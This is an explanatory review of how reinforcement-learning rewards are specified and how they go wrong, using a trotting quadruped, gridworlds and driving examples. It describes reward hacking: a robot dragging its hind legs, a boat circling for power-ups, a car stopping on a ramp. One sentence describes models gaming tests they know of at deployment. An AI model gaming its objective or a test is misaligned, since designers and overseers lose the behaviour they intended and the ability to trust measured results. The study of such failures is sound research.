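# Specifying behaviour in reinforcement learning without relying on a hand-written reward: methods and the risk of misspecification

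## What a designer has to specify

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. At each step the program observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the program to maximise the total reward. Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a designer only needs to know how to rate attempts at a task, not how to solve it, so the trained program can become better at the task than any person who might have demonstrated it. However, the designer must express the rating as a function that a computer can evaluate at every step. People who want a robot to move in a certain way seldom have such a function, only a mental picture, a sentence or a video clip.

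### A robot that should trot

Suppose a designer wants a four-legged robot to trot forward at 0.5 metres per second. In a trot, the front-left and rear-right legs move together, then the front-right and rear-left, in a steady two-beat rhythm. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) trained this gait in simulation and then ran it on a real Unitree Go2, a commercial quadruped with twelve motorised joints, three to a leg. Fifty times a second, the controller reads 45 numbers and sends one command to each joint. The numbers are the angle and speed of each joint, the rotation rate of the trunk, the direction of gravity, the commanded velocity and the controller's previous twelve commands.

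This is a continuous control problem, meaning that each action is a set of real numbers (how far to bend each knee) rather than a choice from a finite list (which chess piece to move). Dividing each joint's range into steps does not remove the difficulty, because ten settings for each of twelve joints already make $10^{12}$ possible actions.

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a transition distribution $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for the next state, a reward function $R(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. For the robot, a state is the position and velocity of every part of its body, and the physics simulator supplies $P$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. The controller may read only part of the state. The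 Go2's 45 numbers leave out the speed of the trunk over the ground. The simulator has the exact value, so a reward computed in simulation can depend on that speed even though the controller never reads it.

A policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does, here a neural network with 45 inputs and 12 outputs. Running a policy $\pi$ from a starting state produces a trajectory $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

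$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Roy notes that, as a rule of thumb, the rewards that matter lie within about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Sadikoglu and colleagues used 0.99 for the trot, which gives about 100 steps, or two seconds of movement. A reward two seconds away counts a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

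Several methods work with a different description of a policy, its visitation distribution, which records how often the policy visits each state:

$$d_\pi(s) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, \Pr(S_t = s \mid \pi)$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Without discounting, if the robot has all four feet on the ground in 300 steps out of 1,000, those states have a combined probability of 0.3. The same definition works for pairs of state and action, and the expected return is then $Z$ times the average reward under this distribution, $J(\pi) = Z\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_\pi}[R(s,a)]$. Two policies with the same visitation distribution over states and actions therefore have the same expected return for any reward function.

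The full state of a robot runs to dozens of numbers, and a specification normally refers to only a few of them. *BRAXLINES* (Gu, Diaz and colleagues, 2021), a toolkit for generating behaviours in simulation, lets the user choose them through a feature function, $o(s)$. For the trot, $o(s)$ might be forward velocity alone, or forward velocity plus four yes-or-no flags for which feet touch the ground.

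The choice of $o(s)$ limits which behaviours the reward can distinguish. Suppose that $o(s)$ is forward velocity and the reward is a function of it, such as $-|v_x - 0.5|$. Sadikoglu and colleagues describe how a quadruped can earn a high reward for forward motion by pulling itself along with its front legs while its hind legs drag. If the dragging robot holds 0.5 metres per second as steadily as a trotting one, the two policies have the same distribution over $o(s)$ and, by the identity above, the same expected return. No other function of velocity will separate them, so the designer has to add another quantity, such as foot contacts.

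### Behaviour, task metric and reward

Discussions of reward design often conflate the behaviour a designer wants, the metric the designer uses to judge a trained policy, and the reward that training maximises.

The wanted behaviour is a matter of human judgement. Sadikoglu and colleagues write it as a discrepancy between a trajectory and what the user meant by the task, and they treat that discrepancy as an implicit human criterion which their method never evaluates directly. The task metric is something a designer can compute in its place. For the trot they used

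$$100 \cdot S \cdot V \cdot C \cdot M$$

where $S$ is a score for survival (not falling over), $V$ for tracking the commanded velocity, $C$ for coordination of the foot contacts and $M$ for smoothness. Because the factors multiply, a robot that stays upright and holds its speed while dragging its hind legs still does badly, since $C$ pulls the whole product down. They computed this metric from the simulator's record of 1,000-step runs, with a command of 0.5 metres per second, and kept it apart from the reward. The reward is the number that the learning algorithm receives at each of those steps.

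Differences in terminology between fields add to the confusion. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) compares the terms: a reward scores one step, a return scores a trajectory and a performance metric scores a policy, but researchers in evolutionary algorithms use "fitness", utility theorists use "utility", and control engineers use "cost", which they minimise. In papers on reward design, "fitness" usually means the task metric.

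*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reason for not training on the task metric directly. A reward that matches the task exactly is often sparse, for example 1 on success and 0 otherwise, and an algorithm can struggle to learn from so little information. The trot metric yields one number for about twenty seconds of movement. An untrained robot that falls over at once will score close to zero whichever leg it moved first, which leaves the algorithm very little to learn from. Designers therefore write a denser reward that gives feedback at every step, and hope that a policy that maximises it will also do well on the metric.

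The metric can also fail to capture the intended behaviour. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), two raters watched videos of policies trained on walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid. Of 67 policies, nine reached at least 75% of the benchmark's own score, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then scripted two policies by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned comparable scores. Two raters is a very small panel, but almost anyone would agree that rocking in place is not walking.

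A proxy objective is a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants, and it is what training optimises; forward speed is a proxy for trotting. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward function as written and the designer's intent, such as the missing term for foot contacts. Reward hacking is scoring highly on the proxy objective through behaviour the designer did not want, as the dragging robot does. A well-known case, which opens *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022), is a boat in a racing game that spins in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. People also use "reward hacking" more loosely. The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes exploiting a faulty training reward from gaming a task at deployment, where a model satisfies a test it is aware of without doing what the test was for. Only the first sense applies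 to a walking controller, because it doesn't know of any test.

### The reward design problem

If the reward may differ from the task metric, a designer needs some way to say which reward is best. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this into an optimisation problem. Fix a learning algorithm, the environments in which the agent has to cope, and a fitness function $F$, which is their name for the task metric. Then search the space of reward functions for the one whose agent scores highest on $F$. In the notation of *MLREF* (2026), a recent system in which language models write rewards, the problem is

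$$\pi_R = \mathscr{A}(\mathcal{E}, R), \qquad R^{*} = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} F(\pi_R)$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the environment, $\mathscr{A}$ the learning algorithm and $\mathcal{R}$ the set of candidate rewards. There is one search inside another. The inner search is ordinary training, which maximises return under $R$ and makes no use of $F$. The outer search compares the resulting policies by $F$ alone. Every comparison costs a training run, and for the trot Sadikoglu and colleagues spent about 98 million simulated steps on each candidate reward. At fifty steps a second that comes to roughly 23 days of walking.

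In the slightly different 2009 version, Singh and colleagues apply $F$ to the agent's whole history, including its clumsy early stages, and average over a distribution of environments. A reward can therefore score higher because it makes learning faster, even if the final behaviour is no better.

One of their experiments shows how far the best reward can lie from the metric. An agent lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness goes up by one for every step on which the agent is not hungry, and water adds nothing. But a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a value to the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The obvious choice, which copies the metric by paying for "not hungry" and giving zero otherwise,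 did very poorly. The best reward was this one:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

This reward is 0.04 lower for a hungry agent that is also thirsty than for one that is only hungry, although $F$ does not include thirst. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one had some penalty for thirst, but rewards that penalised it too heavily produced agents that drank well and ate too little.

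Singh and colleagues suggest that the metric-copying reward failed because it did not encourage enough exploration. The agent starts with value estimates close to zero for every action. Under small negative rewards, the estimate for an action that leads nowhere soon falls below those for untried actions, so the agent tries something new. A reward of zero does not have this effect. The small negative rewards therefore help because the learner is limited, not because the metric is wrong. The main claim of *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) is that a well-chosen reward that differs from the designer's goal can compensate for an agent's limitations. Because the best reward depends on the learner and its environment, Booth and colleagues define an optimal reward relative to a set of learning contexts, each a combination of algorithm, settings and environment.

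All of this takes $F$ as given, but later work has had to consider how a designer can access it. *STRIDE* (2025), on humanoid locomotion, assumes that $F$ can be accessed only by scoring a finished policy. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), on a racing game, goes further and rules out any use of $F$ during the search, for two reasons. Success may be too vague or too complicated to put into numbers, and if $F$ means the verdict of human experts, asking for it throughout training is too expensive. Writing the metric can then be as hard as writing the reward. Even measuring which feet are on the ground requires decisions. For some of their other gaits, Sadikoglu and colleagues counted a foot as touching when it was less than 5 centimetres up, added a fallback rule for feet that this threshold missed, and smoothed the result over five steps. The reward design problem defines a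 good reward once a sound metric exists, but it doesn't help a designer get from the behaviour to the metric.

### Behaviour engineering

The idea that producing behaviour deserves its own engineering discipline is older than deep learning. In *Robot Shaping*, Dorigo and Colombetti (1994) borrowed the word "shaping" from the psychologist B. F. Skinner to describe training robots by reward and punishment. Colombetti, Dorigo and Borghi (1996) then proposed "Behavior Engineering" as a new technological area that would do for autonomous robots what software engineering does for programs. They tried their method, Behavior Analysis and Training, on two mobile robots and a manipulator arm.

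*Crawling Towards the Light*, Shalizi's 1999 review of Dorigo and Colombetti's book on training robots, describes a separate piece of code, the reinforcement program, that watched the robot and constantly rewarded or punished it. Each reward or punishment strengthened or weakened the if-then rules behind the latest action. The designer split a complex behaviour into simple ones. To get a robot that chases lights but runs for shelter at a loud noise, the designer would train one module to follow lights, another to run for shelter, and then a coordinator to choose between them. Learning was faster because each module could ignore the inputs it didn't need. Rewards for the simple behaviours were often not too hard to devise. Rewards for the coordinator were harder, because rewarding local decisions had to produce the right behaviour overall.

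In the 1990s, then, behaviour engineering still went through a reward that somebody wrote by hand. Gu and colleagues used the phrase more broadly in 2021. They argued that reward engineering, the writing and tuning of a reward function until training yields the wanted behaviour, is only one way to specify complex behaviour and sometimes not the easiest. They also set out what each of their alternatives demands of the user. To match a target distribution, the user supplies a feature function and the distribution that its values should follow. To discover a range of skills without a target, the feature function can be enough. Extended to the other forms of specification, the same accounting looks like this:

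| Form of specification | What the designer supplies |
|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | A formula for the reward at each step, with a weight on every term |
| Constraints or logical rules | Tests that the behaviour must pass, and how often it may fail them |
| Target distribution or recorded motion | A feature function, with a sketch or recording of the values it should take |
| Skill discovery | A feature function, then a choice among the skills that training turns up |
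| Human comparisons | Judgements about which of two clips comes closer to the wanted behaviour |
| Description in words | A sentence such as "trot forward at 0.5 metres per second", usually with an account of the robot and simulator |
| Interactive tools | Time spent watching trained policies and correcting the specification |

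## Writing a reward function by hand, and what it costs

Designers usually specify a behaviour by writing the reward by hand. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis et al., 2022) divides this work into four steps: describe the wanted behaviour, write a reward function whose best policy would behave that way, train a policy, and look at what it does. The result is seldom right the first time, so the designer edits the reward and goes through another long training run.

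### The trot as a weighted sum

A hand-written reward is normally a sum of terms, each with its own weight. A simple one for the trot could be

$$r_t = w_v\, e^{-(v_x-0.5)^2/\sigma} + w_c\, c_t - w_a \lVert a_t-a_{t-1}\rVert^2 - w_u \lVert u_t\rVert^2$$

Here $v_x$ is forward speed, $c_t$ is the share of the four feet that are on or off the ground when the trot requires it, $a_t-a_{t-1}$ is the change in the joint commands since the last step, and $u_t$ is the list of motor torques. The last two terms discourage jerky and wasteful movement.

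Suppose the designer picks $\sigma = 0.5$, $w_v = 1$ and $w_c = 0.5$. A perfect trot then earns 1.5 per step before penalties. A robot that stands still on all four feet incurs almost no penalties. It earns $e^{-0.5} = 0.61$ for its speed and 0.25 for its contacts, because two of its feet are always where a trot would have them, for a total of 0.86 per step. If the penalties for trotting exceed 0.64 per step, standing still is a better policy than trotting.

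Even with smaller penalties, the robot may stay standing. If the penalties total 0.4, a good trot earns 1.1, which beats standing. But a half-trained robot that moves at 0.2 metres per second with half its contacts right earns only about 0.69 after the same penalties. Learning usually proceeds by small improvements, and here the first steps away from standing lower the score. A smaller $\sigma$ does not fix this. At $\sigma = 0.05$, the standing robot gets almost nothing for speed, but a robot that has just reached 0.1 metres per second gets only 0.04.

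A designer watching a video of the standing robot can't tell which of these has happened. Deep reinforcement learning isn't guaranteed to find the best policy, so a robot trained on a correct reward can still behave badly. Roy and colleagues conclude that, in practice, designers have to work out which reward will lead a particular algorithm to a satisfactory policy, which is much harder to reason about than which reward describes the task.

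Real controllers have more terms than this one. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* puts the traditional number for humanoid robots at "often 20+", and recent papers are not far off:

- *MASH* (2025), a humanoid walking controller, names fifteen. They include a weight of 3.5 for following reference joint positions, 1.5 for forward and sideways speed, and 1.2 for a contact term that adds 1 for each foot in the right phase and subtracts 0.3 for each foot in the wrong one.
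- *ULC* (2025), for humanoids that walk while using their arms, lists at least fourteen, with separate terms for sliding feet, foot forces, joint limits and the effort of the waist motors.
- *REACH* (2026), on crawling, includes a penalty for rolling the waist that applies only when the commanded speed and turning rate are both low. Its table also has weights of −0.75 for uneven timing and −0.3 for support on one side of the body.
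- *SSR* (2026), on crossing rough ground, has weights at two levels. Each term has one, and the groups of terms have their own: 1.0 for locomotion, 0.25 for footholds and 0.2 for style.

Some reward terms have little to do with the task. *FORGE* (2026) first trains a policy on a simplified humanoid model whose arms have no inertia, so hand positions hardly affect the motion. It still rewards arm swinging, to give the next training stage more natural motions to copy. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers set the weights of reward terms by trial and error partly because they have no principled way to trade off quantities in different units, such as metres per second and newton-metres.

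### Why weights interact

Roy and colleagues measured how quickly the search for weights gets out of hand. Their agent had to reach a goal in a simulated arena while meeting up to three requirements: look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. The reward subtracted a fixed penalty for every step on which the agent broke a requirement:

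$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - w_1 \mathbf{1}[\text{not looking}] - w_2 \mathbf{1}[\text{in lava}] - w_3 \mathbf{1}[\text{no energy}]$$

A grid search covered seven values for the weight on each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, in every combination. That took 7 runs for one requirement, 49 for two and 343 for three. Each run lasted three million steps, and the resulting policy was tested on 1,000 episodes.

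With the marker alone, all seven weights met the requirement, and many also gave good navigation. With lava added, only two of the 49 runs produced a policy that met both requirements and performed well. One used penalties of 0.10 and 2.0, and the other 0.25 and 1.0. With all three requirements, none of the 343 runs succeeded.

The visitation distribution helps to explain this. Let $p_k$ be the share of steps on which a policy breaks requirement $k$, with later steps discounted. The expected return is then

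$$J_{R'}(\pi) = J_R(\pi) - Z\,(w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + w_3 p_3)$$

The designer wants $p_1$ below 0.10 and the other two below 0.01, but these thresholds do not appear in the formula. The designer can only set the penalties and observe the resulting shares, and the best policy depends on all the penalties together. A higher penalty on lava, for example, favours longer detours. A longer route has more steps on which the agent can look away from the marker or run low on energy, so the old penalties for those may no longer work. The agent ignores the requirements if the penalties are too low and gives up on the goal if they are too high.

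The grid was coarse, and a good combination may lie between its points. Roy and colleagues ran the search to motivate their own method, which adjusts the weights during training, and they acknowledge that expertise or a cleverer search would help. Their method met all three requirements and two more in the same arena, so the task was possible, although those runs lasted ten million steps instead of three million. Still, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of terms in any task. Trying seven values for each of the fifteen terms in *MASH* would take about 4.7 trillion runs.

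When a fall ends the episode, the signs of the rewards matter as well as their sizes. Suppose that penalties outweigh rewards early in training, so that each step scores −0.2. With a discount of 0.99, a robot that stays up for 1,000 steps gets about −20, while one that topples after 20 steps gets about −3.6, so falling quickly earns the higher return. Roy and colleagues describe this effect and its opposite, in which steady bonuses lead an agent to put off finishing. Adding a constant to the reward at every step can therefore change the agent's behaviour. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, notes that such a shift is harmless only if all trajectories from a state have the same length. *ULC* includes a separate penalty for ending the episode.

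### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

A designer's weights may work only for the algorithm on which they were tuned. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. To study the effects of designing rewards this way, they used a version of Hungry Thirsty, the food-and-water gridworld of Singh and colleagues, with episodes of 200 steps. They gave each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst one of nine values from −1 to 1 and dropped reward functions that obviously described the wrong task. With each of the remaining 5,196, they trained an agent using Q-learning, a basic algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. They ranked the reward functions by how many steps the agent spent not hungry over the whole of training, then changed one setting and ranked them again.

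The rankings were barely correlated. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the correlation was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05. At 0.07, a reward function that beats another under one setting also beats it under the other only about 54% of the time. One reward function gave a reward of 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 trials with this function, the agent was well fed for an average of about 12,600 steps with a discount factor of 0.99 and about 94,300 with 0.8.

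Booth and colleagues then compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that people had written. The correlation between two algorithms' scores was between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six pairs, and 0.25 for the sixth. Noise probably explains part of this, since each score averaged only ten runs, but the repeated trials confirm that some of the differences are large and real. The discount factor is a special case because it changes the problem as well as the learner. At 0.8, an agent looks about five steps ahead, and many of the walks between food and water are longer than that.

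Next, they watched 30 people design rewards for this task. The participants came from four American research universities, and all had some training in reinforcement learning. Seventeen were PhD students and seven were advanced undergraduates, so "experts" overstates the experience of some of them. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and a top-ten result earned a $10 bonus. On average they tried 4.1 different rewards. Any of the available algorithms could learn from the plain task metric, yet 97% of participants added hints of their own to the reward.

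Booth and colleagues classed 15 of the 22 rewards they could assess (68%) as overfitted, meaning that an earlier attempt by the same person did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one of these algorithms, one participant's early attempt scored 138,092 and their final submission scored 1,031. The criterion is strict, since a participant who picked the best reward for one algorithm had no particular reason to care about the others. But people reuse published rewards to compare algorithms, and such comparisons favour the algorithm the original designer used.

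### Judging steps when the algorithm adds them up

More worryingly, 53% of the study's 30 participants submitted a reward that did not encode the task, so even a perfect learner would have ended up with the wrong behaviour. Booth and colleagues checked each submission by comparing its best policy with the best policy for the task metric. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards encoded the task, compared with only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

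The main cause was that most participants (83%) ranked the four situations from best to worst and gave each a number to match. One participant gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 to being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 to being both. These are sensible ratings of single moments, but the algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over time, and under this reward the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever.

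Suppose the food is nine steps from the water and the agent doesn't get thirsty on the way. It collects 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 while walking, eats for about ten steps at 1 each, gets thirsty, and walks back for nine steps at −1 each. It earns 3.7 over 28 steps, or about 0.13 per step. An agent that stays at the water earns 0.3 on most steps and −1 on the one step in ten when thirst returns, which averages about 0.17 per step. The chance of reaching the food without getting thirsty is also only $0.9^9$, or 39%, so most trips earn less than this.

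Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate, and recognising this did not always help. One of them observed that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but still assigned 0.5 to that state, and the reward function failed when the food was far away. The best reward function that Singh and colleagues found avoids the problem by giving both hungry states negative values, so the agent cannot accumulate positive reward by waiting at the water while hungry.

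All of this comes from one small gridworld with four numbers to set. A reward function for a walking robot has more terms, and there is no exact way to compute the best policy, so a designer would find the same mistake much harder to notice.

### Reward shaping

Many of the extra terms in a hand-written reward are meant to speed up learning. Adding such terms to the task reward is called reward shaping. A badly chosen term can change which policy is best.

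Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to four positions in a row with a goal at the end. Each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step towards the goal.

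With the bonus, a step forward earns a reward of 2 and a step back earns −1, so each step forward and back adds 1 to the total. Riding straight to the goal earns 106. A rider who goes back and forth for long enough earns more than that without ever reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns each state a number, its potential $\Phi(s)$, and pays the agent for changes in potential:

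$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

For the bicycle, without discounting, let the four positions have potentials of −9, −6, −3 and 0, and let the goal have 0. A step forward still gains 3, but a step back now loses 3:

| | Step forward | Step back | Forward and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Bonus for progress | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Potential-based shaping | 2 | −4 | −2 |

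Going round in a loop costs exactly what it did before. The general reason is that the shaping rewards along a trajectory cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero in every state where an episode can end, the sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. If the designer overlooks the condition on endings and a fallen robot keeps a high potential, the policy can gain return by falling. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make the best policy worse on the original task, unless the designer knows more about the task.

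The potential can be a rough guess at how promising a state is. For a robot arm, Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, suggest using the negative distance to the target object. A poor guess does not change the best policy, but it can slow learning. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for Q-learning this shaping has the same effect as adding the potentials to the algorithm's initial estimates. If those estimates are too low, the time needed to first reach a goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

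In practice the gain in speed may be small. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared both kinds of shaping on a humanoid and found that the potential-based form converged only marginally faster. But the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to their weights, as the theory would suggest, because multiplying $F$ by any weight gives another potential-based reward.

However, a potential-based term adds up to the same total for every policy over a whole run, so it cannot make a robot trot when dragging its hind legs would score as well. The contact term in the trot reward is part of what the designer wants, and no theorem ensures that the designer weights it well. Booth and colleagues advise defining two rewards, one to state the problem and one to help the algorithm learn, with the second treated as a setting of the algorithm. Knox adds that a designer who plots the returns from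 both during training can see when the shaped return rises but the true return does not.

### Eight checks

Some faults in a reward function can be found before training. Knox and colleagues drew up eight sanity checks and applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They examined ten of the papers in depth, mostly by writing to the researchers. Failing any of the first four checks means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

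| Check | What the designer looks for | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Hints about how to behave, mixed in with measures of the outcome | 13 of 19 had shaping; of the eight examined in depth, none separated it from the true reward |
| Preference order | Two trajectories that people and the reward rank differently | 7 of 9 gave a higher return for crashing halfway than for staying parked |
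| Risk tolerance | The crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same | None of 9 required driving as safe as a drunk teenager's |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad habits in trained policies that raise the return | No disasters; one racing car took poor lines because its reward favoured the centre of the track |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that people care about and the reward omits, such as passenger comfort | No count |
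| Redundant attributes | One outcome that enters twice, such as a crash penalty plus repair costs | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Changes whose only purpose is to make the agent perform better | All 8 whose researchers described the process |
| Incomplete description | Missing details: reward, discount, length of a step, conditions for ending | Only 1 of 10 papers gave them all |

The preference check takes only a few lines of arithmetic. One reward, published with the driving simulator CARLA, gives 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for a total wreck. Knox and colleagues estimate that a car that crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route scores 501, while a parked car scores 0. Comparing a trotting robot with a standing one is the same kind of check. Six of the seven failures involved ordinary road driving, and the other came from a racing game, where crashing matters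 less.

The risk check catches subtler faults. Isele and colleagues published a reward in 2018 for crossing an intersection: −0.01 per step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. A step lasts 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and covers about 20 metres. It then scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway scores −0.1 − 10 = −10.1, and a car that waits out the 20-second limit scores −1. So this reward passes the preference check. The indifference point is the probability of success $p$ at which setting off and staying put have the same expected return:

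$$-1 = 0.8\,p - 10.1\,(1-p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{9.1}{10.9} \approx 0.835$$

That is about five successful crossings for every crash, or one crash every 0.11 kilometres. Any car that crashes less often scores better by driving than by staying put.

The obvious remedy is a larger penalty. The figures of Knox and colleagues imply that a drunk American aged 16 or 17 drives roughly 2,000 kilometres between collisions. To require even that standard, this reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10. A beginner that crashes constantly would then learn never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and suggest starting from a competent policy, or beginning with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Knox also mentions in the lecture that some training software clips rewards to a fixed range, so a very large collision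 penalty could end up no different from the penalty for a minor fault.

Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. The designer may tune shaping terms that are kept separate from the true reward, and may revise the reward when watching a policy changes their mind about what the task is. Doubling a weight in the true reward because the learning curve looks better fits neither case. Revising the reward after seeing the robot drag its hind legs and realising that foot contacts matter fits the second, because the designer has learned something about the goal.

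### Why designers still write rewards by hand

An advantage of a written reward is that people can inspect it. Anyone with the formula can compare the rewards for a parked car and a crashed one, or for a standing robot and a trotting one, without training anything. Knox and colleagues see no apparent way to evaluate a reward learned from data without already knowing how to score trajectories, and they offer their checks only as a partial test. But inspection has limits, since half the participants in the gridworld study got the task wrong even though they could read all four of their numbers.

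A written reward is also easy to change, and retraining is getting faster. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) cuts the reward to fewer than ten terms, partly so that designers can try out settings faster. At fifteen minutes a run, a search of 49 combinations takes about twelve hours on one machine, and a search of 343 takes about three and a half days. The policies walked over rough terrain and withstood pushes. The same small set of terms worked on two humanoid robots, the G1 and the T1, and with three learning algorithms. This shows that a reward need not be tied to one algorithm, though it doesn't refute Booth and colleagues, because it involves no ranking of alternative rewards.

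Controllers that learn much of their style from recordings still use hand-written reward terms. *T-GMP* (2026) trains a humanoid with a reward for moving like recorded motion, and reports that this makes the policy much less sensitive to the weights on its other reward terms. Those terms include rewards for following the commanded velocity and a joint-speed term with a weight of −0.002. *REACH* also adds weighted terms to a motion-tracking objective, to handle the transitions into and out of a crawl.

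## Recognising when a proxy objective fails

A robot that drags its hind legs after training may be maximising a faulty reward, or it may have failed to learn from a sound one. More training will only reinforce the dragging if the reward is faulty, but rewriting the reward may spoil a sound one if the problem is in the learning.

### The same behaviour from two causes

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a teaching gridworld in which both failures occur. An agent starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid and receives a reward of 10 for reaching the opposite corner, eight steps away. Any other step gives a reward of −0.1. Two pits, each four steps from the start, end the episode with a reward of −10, and students can change this value.

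When the pit reward was +5, an agent trained with Q-learning ended up in a pit in all ten runs. When it was +20, the same thing happened. Jueng then computed the best possible policy under each reward, which is easy with only 25 cells. With a discount factor of 0.95, reaching a reward $R$ in $n$ steps has a return of

$$0.95^{\,n-1} R - 0.1\sum_{k=0}^{n-2} 0.95^{k}$$

| Destination | Steps | Return |
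|---|---|---|
| Goal (+10) | 8 | 6.38 |
| Pit at +5 | 4 | 4.00 |
| Pit at +20 | 4 | 16.86 |

The best policy switches from the goal to the pit at a pit reward of about 7.77. At +20, the pit is therefore the best destination under the reward as written, and the agent has learned correctly from a bad objective. At +5, the goal is still better, but the agent misses it because the pit is closer and ends the episode, leaving little chance to find the goal and learn its value. Jueng reports first mistaking the +5 case for reward hacking.

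Jueng calls the +5 case an exploration failure, but the reward also contributes, because the same algorithm finds the goal with the original −10. The change to +5 left the best policy the same but kept the algorithm from learning it, so a designer could fix the problem by changing either the reward or the exploration.

For a robot with twelve joints, we have to use the preference check of Knox and colleagues in place of the best policy. If the dragging robot scores higher than a controller that moves acceptably, the reward is misspecified, whatever the best policy may be. If the acceptable controller scores higher, training has missed a better policy, but the reward may still be misspecified, because a third behaviour, worse than dragging, might outscore both.

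### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts faulty rewards into three kinds. Suppose a city wants short commutes and little hard acceleration, because hard acceleration raises emissions.

- Misweighting: the reward contains the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative importance. It counts both commute time and acceleration, but charges too little for acceleration.
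- Ontological misspecification: the reward uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average speed instead of average commute time.
- Wrong scope: the reward covers only part of the domain. If the city measures speed only on highways, a controller can push the congestion onto local streets.

A designer can repair misweighting by changing the weights, but this does not help when the proxy measures the wrong quantity, such as average speed instead of commute time, or when it covers only part of the road network, such as highways but not side streets.

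Pan and colleagues built nine faulty rewards of these kinds in four simulators, covering road traffic, the response to COVID, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each faulty reward, varying the size of the neural networks by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand, and also scored them on the true reward. Larger networks did worse on the true reward in five of the nine cases: one of the four misweighted rewards, three of the four ontological ones and the only one with the wrong scope. Nine cases are too few to say which kind is most dangerous.

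In four of the five cases the drop was abrupt. In one, an automated car has to merge from a ramp onto a busy highway, and its reward is the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. Suppose merging slows all twenty cars to 20 metres per second, while stopping lets the other nineteen drive at 25. Stopping then raises the average speed from 20 to 23.75, even though the passengers in the stopped car never arrive.

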